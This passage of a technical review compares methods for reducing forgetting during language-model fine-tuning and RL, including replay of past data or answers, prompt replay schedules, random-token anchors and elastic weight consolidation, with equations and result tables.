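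Kotha and Liang suggest that replay helps because it slightly dampens the instability of the first few fine-tuning steps, and because its varied text makes it harder for a model to overfit to the oddities of a small dataset. Bethune and colleagues saw the same benefit when they fine-tuned on only 900,000 tokens of email, especially in small models. Replay helped most when the target material had been rare in pretraining, and it stopped helping when most of the target data had already appeared there.

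Kotha and Liang measured performance only on the target task, not how much the models forgot. Their results still remove one reason for leaving replay out, since a moderate amount need not hurt performance on that task when target data are scarce.

### Replaying past successes in reinforcement learning

A model can also forget during RL on a fixed set of prompts. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a prompt when its answers are all right or all wrong, because every answer's score equals the group's average. The set of prompts it learns from therefore shifts as the model changes. Shen and colleagues call the resulting forgetting endogenous because training itself causes this shift in the data.

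They tested this explanation by training without RL on answers that RL had produced. In six combinations of model and subject, they ran GRPO and saved every correct answer that scored above its group's average. They then trained copies of the original model on these answers by SFT, in a single pass. One copy saw the answers in the order RL had produced them, and another saw them in random order. Everything else was the same.

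The original order led to a larger unrecovered loss (the gap between a model's best and current performance on each prompt) than random order in all six cases. It also led to lower pass@64 in five cases and lower pass@1 in four, although it always produced a larger attained gain during training. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned coding, the original order gave an unrecovered loss of 12.4 points and a pass@64 of 71.2%, compared with 4.3 points and 77.6% for random order. The difference remained when Shen and colleagues put back the answers to prompts that the model always solved, so leaving them out was not the main cause.

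A developer can't shuffle answers the model hasn't produced yet, but can keep the old ones. Shen and colleagues first tested this in the ordered SFT runs, where they added a batch of earlier answers to each step and weighted it the same as the new batch. In all six cases, unrecovered loss fell by 0.8 to 6.9 points and pass@64 rose. Pass@1 rose in three cases and fell in three.

For RL, they added a similar term to the GRPO objective:

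J = J_GRPO + λ · E[ ln πθ(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| ],

where y⁺ is a correct answer saved from earlier in the run, |y⁺| is its length in tokens, and λ is 0.1. This has the same form as PPO-ptx, with the model's own past successes in place of pretraining text.

The software chooses each saved prompt with probability proportional to (1 − s) · c, where s is the success rate when the model last attempted the prompt, and c drops to 0 when the prompt is replayed, then climbs back to 1 over one pass through the training set. Among prompts not replayed recently, one with a success rate of 0.2 is eight times as likely to be chosen as one with a rate of 0.9. Without c, a prompt with an outdated low success rate could be replayed repeatedly.

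The table compares GRPO with and without replay. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. In cryptarithms, the model must work out which digit each letter stands for.

| Subject and model | Pass@1: GRPO | With replay | Pass@64: before RL | GRPO | With replay | Unrecovered loss: GRPO | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4 | 96.6 | 76.4 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
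| Cryptarithms, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 | 58.6 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 59.4 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.1 | 25.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 62.7 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B | 19.7 | 19.9 | 60.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 41.3 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.0 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.7 | 67.0 | 85.8 | 80.0 | 83.5 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
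| Coding, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5 | 59.6 | 80.8 | 69.8 | 77.9 | 9.1 | 6.6 |

In mathematics and coding, GRPO alone lowered pass@64 to 6 to 18 points below its level before RL. With replay, it fell by at most 3 points. Replay also reduced the attained gain in these subjects, so the models peaked lower, but they kept more of what they had learned. For Qwen3-8B, replay reduced the attained gain from 28.2 points to 22.1 and the unrecovered loss by 13 points, so the model finished 6.9 points higher than without replay.

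The cryptarithm result has a different cause. Without replay, the model largely stopped improving within 150 steps. It had forgotten how to solve some puzzles and no longer produced any correct answers to them, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. Replaying saved answers let the model relearn those solutions.

Shen and colleagues also tried a reverse-KL penalty with β at 0.001 and 0.01. In mathematics, the model learned less with either setting than with replay and still lost more. In coding, the stronger penalty kept pass@64 high but sharply limited learning. The penalty uses the original model as its reference, so it does not protect anything learned since. Replay also kept training stable at learning rates that made ordinary GRPO collapse, which adding a KL penalty did not reliably do.

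The comparison somewhat favours replay, because both versions took the same number of steps but the replay runs also trained on 256 to 2,048 saved answers at each step. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the tests covered the same subject as the training. These runs therefore show how to keep a model from losing mathematical ability while it trains on mathematics, but they did not test whether replaying mathematics would protect other abilities, such as French.

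### Old prompts with fresh answers

Continual Prompt Replay (CPR), the method that Qiu compared with a KL penalty, saves only the prompts and has the current model answer them again. *Beyond Forgetting* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced it for models that learn several tasks in sequence by RL. CPR replaces some of the current task's prompts with earlier ones that the model gets right only some of the time, and scores the new answers in the usual way.

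They tested it on five sequences of four to ten reasoning tasks, using a 4-billion-parameter model for text and a 7-billion-parameter model for images. Plain RL on one task after another caused little forgetting, with scores on earlier tasks falling by an average of 2.5 points. But the final scores reached only 88% of those from training on all the tasks together. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the models learning each task less well.

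Luo and colleagues split each method's effect on the final average, in points compared with plain sequential RL, into three parts.

| Method | Better start on later tasks | Learning the current task | Keeping earlier tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | +0.6 | −5.0 | +5.4 | +1.1 |
| Penalty on changing important weights | −1.7 | +0.4 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
| CPR | +2.4 | +4.9 | −0.9 | +6.4 |

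CPR caused slightly more forgetting than plain RL, but its final scores were still much higher, averaging 103% of those from joint training. The KL penalty prevented the most forgetting of the three methods, but the model also learned less, which offset nearly all of that benefit.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning tasks help one another. They calculated the direction in which each task in a sequence of ten text tasks would change the weights. For 82% of pairs, the directions partly agreed, so practice on one task tended to improve the other. This may not hold for abilities as different as polite conversation and Python, in which case CPR's benefit could be smaller.

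Replay helped in this experiment only when the answers were fresh. On the same ten tasks, the final average was 49.9% without replay, 63.3% with CPR, and 47.5% when the team reused answers from an earlier version of the model. Shen and colleagues did get good results from saved answers, and how each team used them probably matters. In Luo and colleagues' test, old answers replaced fresh ones in the RL batch, although they no longer reflected what the model would do. Shen and colleagues did not change the RL batch and instead added a separate supervised loss term, with a small weight, for saved correct answers.

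Each approach also suits a different stage of forgetting. Fresh answers show what the model currently gets wrong. Once the model never gets a prompt right, as happened with the cryptarithms, fresh answers no longer help, but a saved solution still does.

### Choosing what to replay and when

CPR favours prompts that the model answers correctly only some of the time. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead returns to mastered prompts, those for which every sampled answer was correct. GRPO gets no training signal from these prompts, but updates from other prompts can still make the model worse at them. When Qin and colleagues rechecked mastered prompts during one run, the model got some answers wrong in 21% of 1,275 cases. In a separate experiment, they started from the same checkpoint and reviewed the same prompts either immediately or after 5, 10,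 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the model fell behind the version with immediate review.

The ReMind method places a random quarter of newly mastered prompts in a queue. Every fifth step, prompts from the front of the queue replace a tenth of the batch, and the model answers them again. A prompt leaves the queue if all the answers are right and goes to the back if any is wrong. These reviews make up about 2% of all prompts. An 8-billion-parameter model that handles images and text averaged 57.9% on eight tests before training, 60.3% after GRPO and 64.1% after GRPO with ReMind. The best method that reused saved answers reached 62.0%. Raising reviews to 4% or 10% of prompts did not improve results further, possibly because the extra reviews replaced new material.

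For supervised fine-tuning, Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, borrow from research on human memory, in which each review slows later forgetting. Their method gives every training example a memory strength m, which starts at 1 and decays at each step:

m_new = m · e^(−h), with h = (c₁ + c₂ · ℓ) / S.

Here ℓ is the example's rescaled loss, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and S is the example's stability. Examples with a high loss fade faster. Replaying an example resets m to 1 and raises S, so it fades more slowly afterwards. The chance of choosing an example is proportional to m^(−ζ), where ζ sets how strongly the method favours examples with low m.

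Suppose h is 0.1 for one example and 0.05 for another, so the second is twice as stable. After ten steps, their memory strengths are 0.37 and 0.61. With ζ at 1, the first is 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as the second. A separate schedule lengthens the gap between replays as training goes on and reduces the share of old examples in each replay.

Lu and colleagues trained three models on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. The table gives the average of the two mathematics scores and MMLU.

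| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 48.5 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 49.2 | 53.0 | 52.8 |
| Replay when accuracy on old tasks drops | 49.9 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| MSSR | 50.8 | 54.4 | 54.5 |

The gains over the simpler schedules are small here, about one or two points. They were larger in a sequence of eleven tasks, where the model had more time to forget early tasks. Qwen's accuracy on the fifth task, a set of school science questions called ARC, was 38.5% without replay, 43.2% with fixed replay and 56.9% with MSSR. Training took about 5% longer than with fixed replay because MSSR has to track the memory strengths. The contribution of the lengthening gaps is less clear, because the paper reports that comparison twice, with conflicting figures for forgetting.

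For a short fine-tuning run, these results give little reason to use anything more complex than a fixed share of old data. Scheduling matters more when a model goes through many stages and in long RL runs. In long RL runs, the developer already has an up-to-date success rate for each prompt and can use it without extra computation.

### What replay costs

The first difficulty is getting the data, because most pretraining text is unpublished. Anyone who fine-tunes another developer's model usually needs a substitute. Kotha and Liang used a public collection of web text for the Basque model and public chat data for the web-navigation model. These substitutes helped with the new task, but that doesn't show they would protect everything the model had learned from the original data. A developer can also have the model generate its own replay data, or have an earlier checkpoint supply the answers,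 as later sections describe.

Replay also takes computing time. If a share p of the training steps goes to old data, covering the same new data takes 1/(1 − p) times as many steps. That is 1% more steps at a share of 1%, 25% more at 20%, and twice as many at 50%. Kotha and Liang consider this acceptable for most fine-tuning, which takes little compute compared with pretraining. In RL, generating answers takes a large part of the compute. CPR and ReMind keep the number of answers constant by dropping some new prompts, while Shen and colleagues' method generates no extra answers but has to train on the saved ones.

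Too much replay slows or weakens learning. Bethune and colleagues found that models needed more steps to reach their best result as the share of replayed data rose, and that the result got worse once old text displaced too much of the new text. How much is too much depends on the task. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, the limit was lower for code than for mathematics or instruction following, probably because the replayed web text contained almost no code and so did little to support the new skill.

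## Protecting abilities without the original data

Replay is difficult when the original pretraining text is unpublished, and nobody can list every ability worth protecting. For example, training a model to navigate a grid can ruin its ability to count, and a developer who didn't expect that would not have collected counting examples.

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes replaying an open web corpus in place of the original data, using the ordinary next-token loss, since most models learned from similar text. Other methods need no outside text because they use a frozen copy of the model instead.

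### Text sampled from the model itself

Pretraining teaches a language model to imitate its pretraining text, so text sampled from the model should resemble what it learned from. Marek and colleagues turn this into a way of making replay data:

1. Before fine-tuning, freeze a copy of the model as the reference, π0.
2. Give the copy nothing but the special token that marks the start of a document, and let it write until the text reaches a fixed length. Repeat this many times.
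3. During fine-tuning, compute the target loss on the new data as usual.
4. Run both models on some of the sampled texts, compute the forward KL divergence between their next-token probabilities at every position, and add it to the loss with weight λ.

By default, each step uses one sampled text for every four new examples.

*Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) had already proposed unprompted samples, but with the next-token loss in place of KL. That saves memory, because the reference model can go once it has written the samples. On the model's own samples, the two losses even have the same gradient on average. For a sampled text x,

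KL(π0 ‖ πθ) = E[ ln π0(x) ] − E[ ln πθ(x) ], averaged over x from π0.

Training doesn't change the first term, and the second, with its minus sign, is the next-token loss on the sampled text.

The next-token loss is noisier, however. Suppose that fine-tuning has not yet changed anything, and that at some position both models give tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. KL then exerts no push at all. The next-token loss pushes the model towards whichever token the text happens to contain:

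| Token in the text | Push on A's logit | On B's | On C's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Average over the model's own text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over other text, with frequencies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |

While the model's predictions still match the original model's, the gradients of the next-token loss on text sampled from the original cancel over many samples, though not completely in a small batch. On text from another source they don't cancel, so the model learns that source's habits even though it had forgotten nothing. The KL gradient is zero in both cases, because KL compares the two models' predictions and uses the text only as context for them.

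### From toy tasks to a hardware language

Marek and colleagues first trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting the digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Without replay, the model forgot each task after training on others. In a second run, they froze a copy of the model before each new task, had the copy generate examples of the earlier tasks, and included those examples in the loss. The model then forgot none of the tasks.

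They then pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a general web corpus, and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With a strong penalty (λ = 10), KL on self-generated text and KL on real pretraining text led to the least forgetting, and the next-token loss led to only slightly more.

An assistant model is harder to sample from because its conversation training usually teaches it to write only the replies. It may not be able to write realistic user prompts, and nobody knows which prompts would cover everything it learned in pretraining. Marek and colleagues therefore gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the start token, as in pretraining. The first three texts it wrote began as a report on a clinical trial, a piece about the tale of Cinderella and a Python program.

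They fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. KL almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge tests, with either self-generated text or the public pretraining text of another model, OLMo 3. Using the next-token loss on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, probably for the reason in the table's last row. KL is therefore worth considering for developers who replay substitute text, as *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay* proposes, although it requires running a second model.

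This was the only experiment at the billion-parameter scale. Its three tests are multiple-choice, and Joshi and colleagues found that scores on tests of this kind stay comparatively stable. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the assistant could still write a good answer.

### Replaying an assistant's own answers

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three assistants of about 4 billion parameters on 9,600 short questions and answers, taken either from engineering documents or from recent biomedical articles. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed scores on MMLU, where the software only compares the probabilities of the answer options, but scores on four tests that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the typical answer shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked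 to write a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, urging them to vote, one model wrote a single eight-word sentence and ignored the lowercase instruction by starting with a capital.

Shi and colleagues start with 9,600 general prompts, split equally among instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation. The original model answers each prompt once. Every fine-tuning step then includes as many of these saved answers as new examples, with a KL penalty at λ = 0.25. They compared this method with applying the retention loss elsewhere. The drop below is the average decline across five tests, and gains on one test don't offset losses on another.

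| Retention loss | Change on IFEval | Average drop | Gain on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| KL on the new answers | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| KL on text sampled from a start token | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Next-token loss on a dataset's answers to the general prompts | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Next-token loss on the model's own answers | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| KL on the model's own answers | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

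With the same number of replayed tokens, replaying text the model generated from a start token removed about two thirds of the forgetting, while replaying its own answers to prompts removed over 90%. An assistant seldom sees unprompted text in use, so preserving its behaviour on such text protects its behaviour in conversation only indirectly. The choice between KL and the next-token loss made much less difference. Who wrote the answers mattered more than the loss. With the same prompts and loss, replaying the dataset's answers resulted in more than twice as much forgetting as replaying the model's own. The dataset's answers had a different style, and the model moved towards it.

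The KL penalty on the new answers looks especially weak here partly because those answers are short, so it applies to about a tenth as many tokens. The five tests also resemble the general prompts. Shi and colleagues did not test abilities missing from the prompts, such as refusing dangerous requests or handling long documents, so the problem of listing what to protect remains.

A developer who has some of the original data can combine it with data generated by the model before fine-tuning. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose post-training data is public. The training mixture included part of that data, and conversations and reasoning that the unmodified model had generated.

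### Random tokens as anchors

Kumar and colleagues go further and replace the text with noise. Their method, Content-Free Anchoring, uses a penalty to keep the trained model's outputs close to the reference model's on inputs called anchors. Each anchor consists of 2,048 tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.

A string of random tokens means nothing, but the model still gives a next-token distribution at every position in it. Before training, the reference model reads each anchor once. The software then stores a summary of its output at each position and removes the reference model from memory. The summary is the average embedding, where a token's embedding e_v is the list of d numbers by which the model represents it:

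m(π) = Σ π(v) · e_v, summed over the vocabulary.

During training, the current model reads a few anchors at each step, and the retention loss is the average over positions of

w · ‖ m(πθ) − m(π0) ‖² / d,

where w is a weight for the position.

Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so this distance is less sensitive to changes of wording than KL is. Suppose "car" has the embedding (1, 0), "automobile" (0.9, 0.1) and "banana" (0, 1), and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Moving 0.3 of probability from "car" to either "automobile" or "banana" gives a forward KL of 0.24 nats. The squared distance between the average embeddings before and after the move is 0.0018 for "automobile" and 0.18 for "banana", a hundred times as much.

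The weight w is the variance of ln π0(v) under the reference model's probabilities, rescaled to average 1 over each anchor. It is zero where the reference model gives one token all the probability and where it gives every token the same probability. Kumar and colleagues want the weight to favour positions where a few tokens are plausible. It does so imperfectly, since two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 give a variance of 0.43, but two tokens with probability 0.5 each give zero.

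Weighting seems to matter more than the choice of distance measure. In one set of runs with random anchors, the largest drop in score on any test was 3.5% with the weighted embedding distance and 5.8% with weighted KL, a difference within the noise of the tests. Without weights, the drops were 11.6% for the embedding distance and 14.5% for KL. Weighted KL also gave the highest score on the new task, 91.9% against 87.0%.

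### Results on models that read images

Kumar and colleagues trained the 2, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that handle images and text. Each run used RL to train a model on one task for 600 steps: navigating a grid, answering questions about medical images, or solving visual puzzles. They added the anchors to GSPO, a variant of GRPO. They tested the trained models on ten other benchmarks covering science and mathematics, everyday images, charts, documents and counting.

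The table gives the change on whichever benchmark declined most. This change is the first point of the worst-k curve. GRPO here includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

| Task | 2B: GRPO | Random anchors | 4B: GRPO | Random anchors | 8B: GRPO | Random anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −40.5% | −3.5% | −1.2% | −0.1% | −15.0% | −3.1% |
| Medical images | −31.4% | −0.3% | −25.0% | −3.6% | −8.1% | −1.8% |
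| Puzzles | −24.8% | −9.1% | −25.8% | −5.5% | −28.5% | −4.4% |

The anchors didn't prevent learning. On navigation, the smallest model rose from 3.5% to 87.0% with them and to 78.7% with GSPO alone.

The next table shows each method's worst result across the nine combinations of task and size. It counts only runs that learned the new task well enough, so a method with few counted runs had fewer chances to produce a bad result.

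| Method | Runs counted | Worst change on any benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 | −100.0% |
| GSPO with elastic weight consolidation, a penalty on changing important weights | 8 | −94.1% |
| GRPO without weight decay | 7 | −67.4% |
| CPO, a penalty on the size of weight changes | 5 | −64.7% |
| GSPO | 9 | −53.2% |
| GRPO with weight decay | 9 | −40.5% |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 1 | −38.2% |
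| GRPO with a KL penalty on the training prompts | 9 | −36.0% |
| Real anchors | 9 | −20.2% |
| Random anchors | 9 | −9.1% |

Some rival methods did well in particular cases, but the best one varied, so a developer could not have known in advance which to pick. Most results come from a single run, but Kumar and colleagues repeated the navigation experiment on the smallest model with three random seeds. The worst loss with random anchors was 3.8%, compared with 3.5% in the original run.

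The real anchors are the most informative comparison, because they use the same penalty on meaningful inputs. Kumar and colleagues chose them from public training sets covering five kinds of ability. For navigation on the smallest model, the number of anchors changed the worst result as follows:

| Anchors | Real | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | −9.3% | −14.6% |
| 640 | −25.5% | −8.6% |
| 1,280 | −14.1% | −3.5% |
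| 2,560 | −13.3% | −3.3% |

Results improved steadily as the number of random anchors increased to 1,280, the number used in the main experiments (about 2.6 million tokens). Using more real anchors brought no consistent benefit. Real anchors are about a quarter as long as random ones, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because 640 random anchors did better than 2,560 real ones, which contain almost as many tokens. Training with random anchors took about 11% longer per step than training with GSPO alone.

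On six further benchmarks, random anchors' advantage over real anchors came mostly from one that tests locating items on a screen. On that benchmark, the model trained with real anchors had started reasoning at length, and the length limit cut off some of its answers. On the other five, the worst loss with random anchors was 7.4%, in reading text in images, an ability the real anchors covered and preserved. The worst loss with real anchors was 6.5%, on diagrams, which they did not cover.

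The method also worked on two other model families, where it cut the worst score drop after GSPO from 43.1% to 5.1% in one and from 48.0% to 3.6% in the other. Its benefit for SFT was less clear. After SFT on medical images, the counting score fell from 82.5 to 17.5 without anchors and to 66.9 with them. The drop with anchors is still 19%, although the paper's text gives the worst remaining drop as 9.1%.

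### Smaller gains on text-only models

RL caused less forgetting in text-only models. Kumar and colleagues trained four of them on tasks such as multiplication and extracting search queries, and the largest loss on any benchmark was 7.2%. Random anchors reduced it to 1.7%, with almost no effect on learning. In the other runs, they reduced losses from 6.2% to 1.5%, from 4.2% to 2.7%, and from 0.9% to 0.2%, and made no real difference where RL alone had caused a loss of only 0.1%.

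For a developer training a text assistant by RL, random anchors are therefore a low-overhead safeguard against a fairly small amount of forgetting. SFT on text usually causes more forgetting, but Kumar and colleagues did not test the anchors in that setting.

### Why meaningless inputs can work

An anchor protects an ability if the weight changes that would damage the ability also change the model's output on the anchor. The anchor doesn't have to resemble the ability for that to happen.

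Take a model with two weights. Its output on a new question is w₁, which training should lower by 1. Its output on an old, unrelated question is w₂, which should stay put. RL learns from random samples, so its updates also jostle w₂ for no good reason. Now add two meaningless inputs, on which the model outputs w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂. If training changes the weights by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the squared changes on these anchors add up to

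(Δ₁ + Δ₂)² + (Δ₁ − Δ₂)² = 2Δ₁² + 2Δ₂².

The total loss is (Δ₁ + 1)² + λ · (2Δ₁² + 2Δ₂²). The loss on the new question doesn't depend on w₂, so even a weak penalty brings Δ₂ back to zero. It does depend on w₁, and at λ = 0.05 the total loss is lowest when Δ₁ is −0.91. The model learns about nine tenths of the new answer and keeps all of the old one, even though neither anchor is related to either question.

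Kumar and colleagues measure this protection with a transfer coefficient:

κ = the largest value of (squared change on the old ability) / (squared change on the anchors),

taken over all the directions in which training moves the weights. For small weight changes, the damage to the old ability is at most κ times the anchor loss. In the example, κ is the largest value of Δ₂² / (2Δ₁² + 2Δ₂²), which is ½. If the only anchor were an input with output w₁, then w₂ could change without affecting it, and κ would be infinite.

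Real examples give a low κ for the abilities they represent, but κ can be infinite for an ability that depends on directions none of them tests. Random inputs vary in every direction, so they give some protection everywhere. Kumar and colleagues prove that if random anchors test every direction in which training moves, real anchors can lower κ by only a limited factor in comparison. They do not prove that κ is small in the deep layers of a large model. Text anchors also can't protect weights they never pass through, such as those of an image encoder that is being trained.

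A test of the argument used a network of 4,810 weights with ten artificial abilities, six of them represented among the real anchors. The rank correlation between κ and accuracy loss was 0.93 when κ was calculated from the directions in which training had actually moved, but about 0.64 when those directions were estimated beforehand. κ is therefore more useful for explaining forgetting than for predicting it. With 2,048 anchors, the worst-hit ability lost 31 points with random anchors and 41 with real ones.

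### Abilities close to the new task

Random anchors fail when the new task and an old ability need the same weights to change in different ways. This happens in the two-weight model from the first section. The old answer, w₁ + w₂, should stay at 1 while w₁ falls from 1 to 0, so w₂ has to rise from 0 to 1. The random anchors penalise any change in w₂, so they hold it at 0, and at λ = 0.05 the old answer drops from 1 to 0.09. Using the old question itself as the anchor makes the penalty (Δ₁ + Δ₂)², so training can bring the whole loss to zero by lowering w₁ to 0 and raising w₂ to 1.

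Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Any method that achieves a given change on the new task must also change an overlapping ability by at least a certain amount, to a close approximation when the weight changes are small. Reaching that minimum requires information about the ability, which random tokens don't contain. To change the ability any less, the model has to learn less of the new task.

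In one of their text experiments, they deliberately created such a conflict by training a model on arithmetic in which the operator symbols had new meanings. The model's score on ordinary school mathematics problems fell from 25.5 to 13.8. They expect part of such a loss to remain when random anchors are used.

Much of the damage that Shi and colleagues found probably belongs to the same category. Giving a short factual answer and writing a letter on request are both ways of replying to a user, so training a model to do the first easily changes how it does the second. That would explain why the content of the replayed text mattered a lot in their experiments but little in Kumar and colleagues'. No one has compared random tokens with an assistant's own answers in the same training run.

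A developer can also combine real and random anchors. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for every ability, an even mixture has a κ at most twice the lower κ of the two sets. In their experiment, the mixture preserved a small network's old abilities nearly as well as random anchors alone, and the network learned the new task slightly better.

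## Restricting or averaging the weights

Replay and anchors limit changes in a model's outputs. A developer can also act on the weights directly, by penalising changes to them, allowing only a narrow class of changes, or moving the trained weights part of the way back to their original values. These methods need little or no old text during training, but they protect an ability only if changes in the weights are a good guide to changes in behaviour.

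### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to a weight more heavily the more the old tasks depend on it. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derive it from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each setting of the weights θ in light of the data. If the old and new data are independent,

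ln p(θ | old, new) = ln p(new | θ) + ln p(θ | old) + constant.

The first term on the right is the loss on the new data with its sign reversed. The second is the posterior from the old task, which contains all the information about the weights from the old data. A developer who kept the exact posterior could discard the old data and still train as if they had both datasets.

Nobody can compute that posterior for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on θ0_i, the weight's value after the old task. The logarithm of a bell curve falls with the square of the distance from its centre, which gives the loss

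L = L_target + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ0_i)².

The importance F_i sets how narrow the curve for weight i is. Suppose two weights have importance 9 and 1, λ is 1, and the new task requires their moves to add up to 1. If each moves by 0.5, the penalty is ½ · (9 · 0.25 + 1 · 0.25) = 1.25. If the important weight moves by 0.1 and the other by 0.9, the penalty is ½ · (9 · 0.01 + 1 · 0.81) = 0.45, the lowest possible value for moves that add up to 1.

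Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same new order. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty that treated all weights as equally important reduced the forgetting but left the network unable to learn the next task properly. With EWC, the network learned new tasks and remembered the earlier ones. In a second test, an agent learned ten Atari games in turn. Human-level play on all ten would earn the maximum total score of 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, while agents with EWC learned to play several games. These networks were tiny by current standards, and F could be calculated from each task's own training data.

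### Estimating importance

F_i is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix:

F_i = E[ ( ∂ ln π0(y | x) / ∂θ_i )² ],

where the average runs over old inputs x and over answers y sampled from the original model. It is large when a small change to the weight strongly alters the probabilities of the model's answers.

The original paper does not explain how to compute this average, and software projects compute it in different ways. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five of these versions by training a network on photographs in ten classes, two classes at a time.

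| How F is computed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No EWC | 69.5 |
| All possible classes, all old images | 84.9 |
| All possible classes, 500 old images | 84.6 |
| One class per image, sampled from the model's predictions | 83.8 |
| The correct class only | 83.3 |
| The correct class only, adding up gradients over a batch before squaring | 83.4 |

The last version is probably the most common, because standard software returns only the summed gradient of a batch. It can underestimate a weight's importance. If two examples have gradients of +1 and −1, their squares average 1, but the square of their sum is 0. Accuracy hardly suffered here, but on a simpler test this version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, so copying λ from another project is risky. Van de Ven recommends the exact calculation on fewer examples. For a language model, that would require a separate gradient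 for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so sampling is more practical.

All five versions need old inputs, so F, like replay, covers only the abilities that those inputs represent.

### The link to KL divergence

EWC is an approximation of a KL penalty on the old inputs. KL(π0 ‖ πθ) is at its minimum of zero when the weights have not moved, so its slope there is zero too. The first term that matters for a small change is therefore the quadratic one:

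KL(π0 ‖ πθ) ≈ ½ · Σᵢ Σⱼ F_ij (θ_i − θ0_i)(θ_j − θ0_j).

Kumar and colleagues prove that F_ij is the full Fisher matrix. EWC keeps only the terms with i = j, so it ignores how one weight can compensate for another.

In the two-weight model, lowering w₁ by 1 and raising w₂ by 1 leaves the old answer unchanged, so the full matrix gives a penalty of zero. EWC penalizes both changes. With squared errors, importance 1 for both weights and λ = 2, training stops at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0. Both answers are then 0.5, the same poor compromise that a penalty on the new question alone produced.

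The quadratic formula also becomes inaccurate when the weights move far. For example, if a model has one weight θ and answers "yes" with probability σ(θ) and otherwise "no", its Fisher information is the probability of "yes" times the probability of "no".

| Weight before | Weight after | Probability of "yes" | Exact KL | Fisher approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
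| 0 | 4 | 0.50 → 0.98 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.98 → 0.02 | 3.86 | 0.57 |

In the last row, the model reverses an answer to which it had assigned a probability near 1, and the approximation gives about a seventh of the true penalty. When the probability is that high, a small change to the weight barely alters the output, so F is close to zero and EWC does little to protect the weight.

Kumar and colleagues checked how long the approximation stays accurate during navigation training of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The distance between the trained and original weights grew from 0.21 at step 60 to 0.65 at step 600. Within about 120 steps, it exceeded the radius within which they consider the quadratic formula reliable. After that, the formula underestimated the true change in outputs by about 5.4%. They measured this with their own method's embedding distance instead of KL, so the figure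 does not directly measure EWC's error.

EWC's results in the same study were erratic. With EWC, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on questions about documents fell from 64.4 to 3.8, a loss of 94.1%, when it learned to answer questions about medical images. On the 2-billion-parameter model, EWC protected other abilities about as well as random anchors did after the same medical training. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the worst loss was 11% with EWC and 53% without it. In the navigation task, EWC mostly held back learning. The smallest model reached 51.1% with the penalty and 78.7% without it.

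Kumar and colleagues attribute the collapse to outdated importance values, but an error of about 5% seems too small to be the only cause. The missing terms between weights, the choice of old examples or a badly tuned λ may also have contributed. Each result comes from one run.

### Penalising distance or movement

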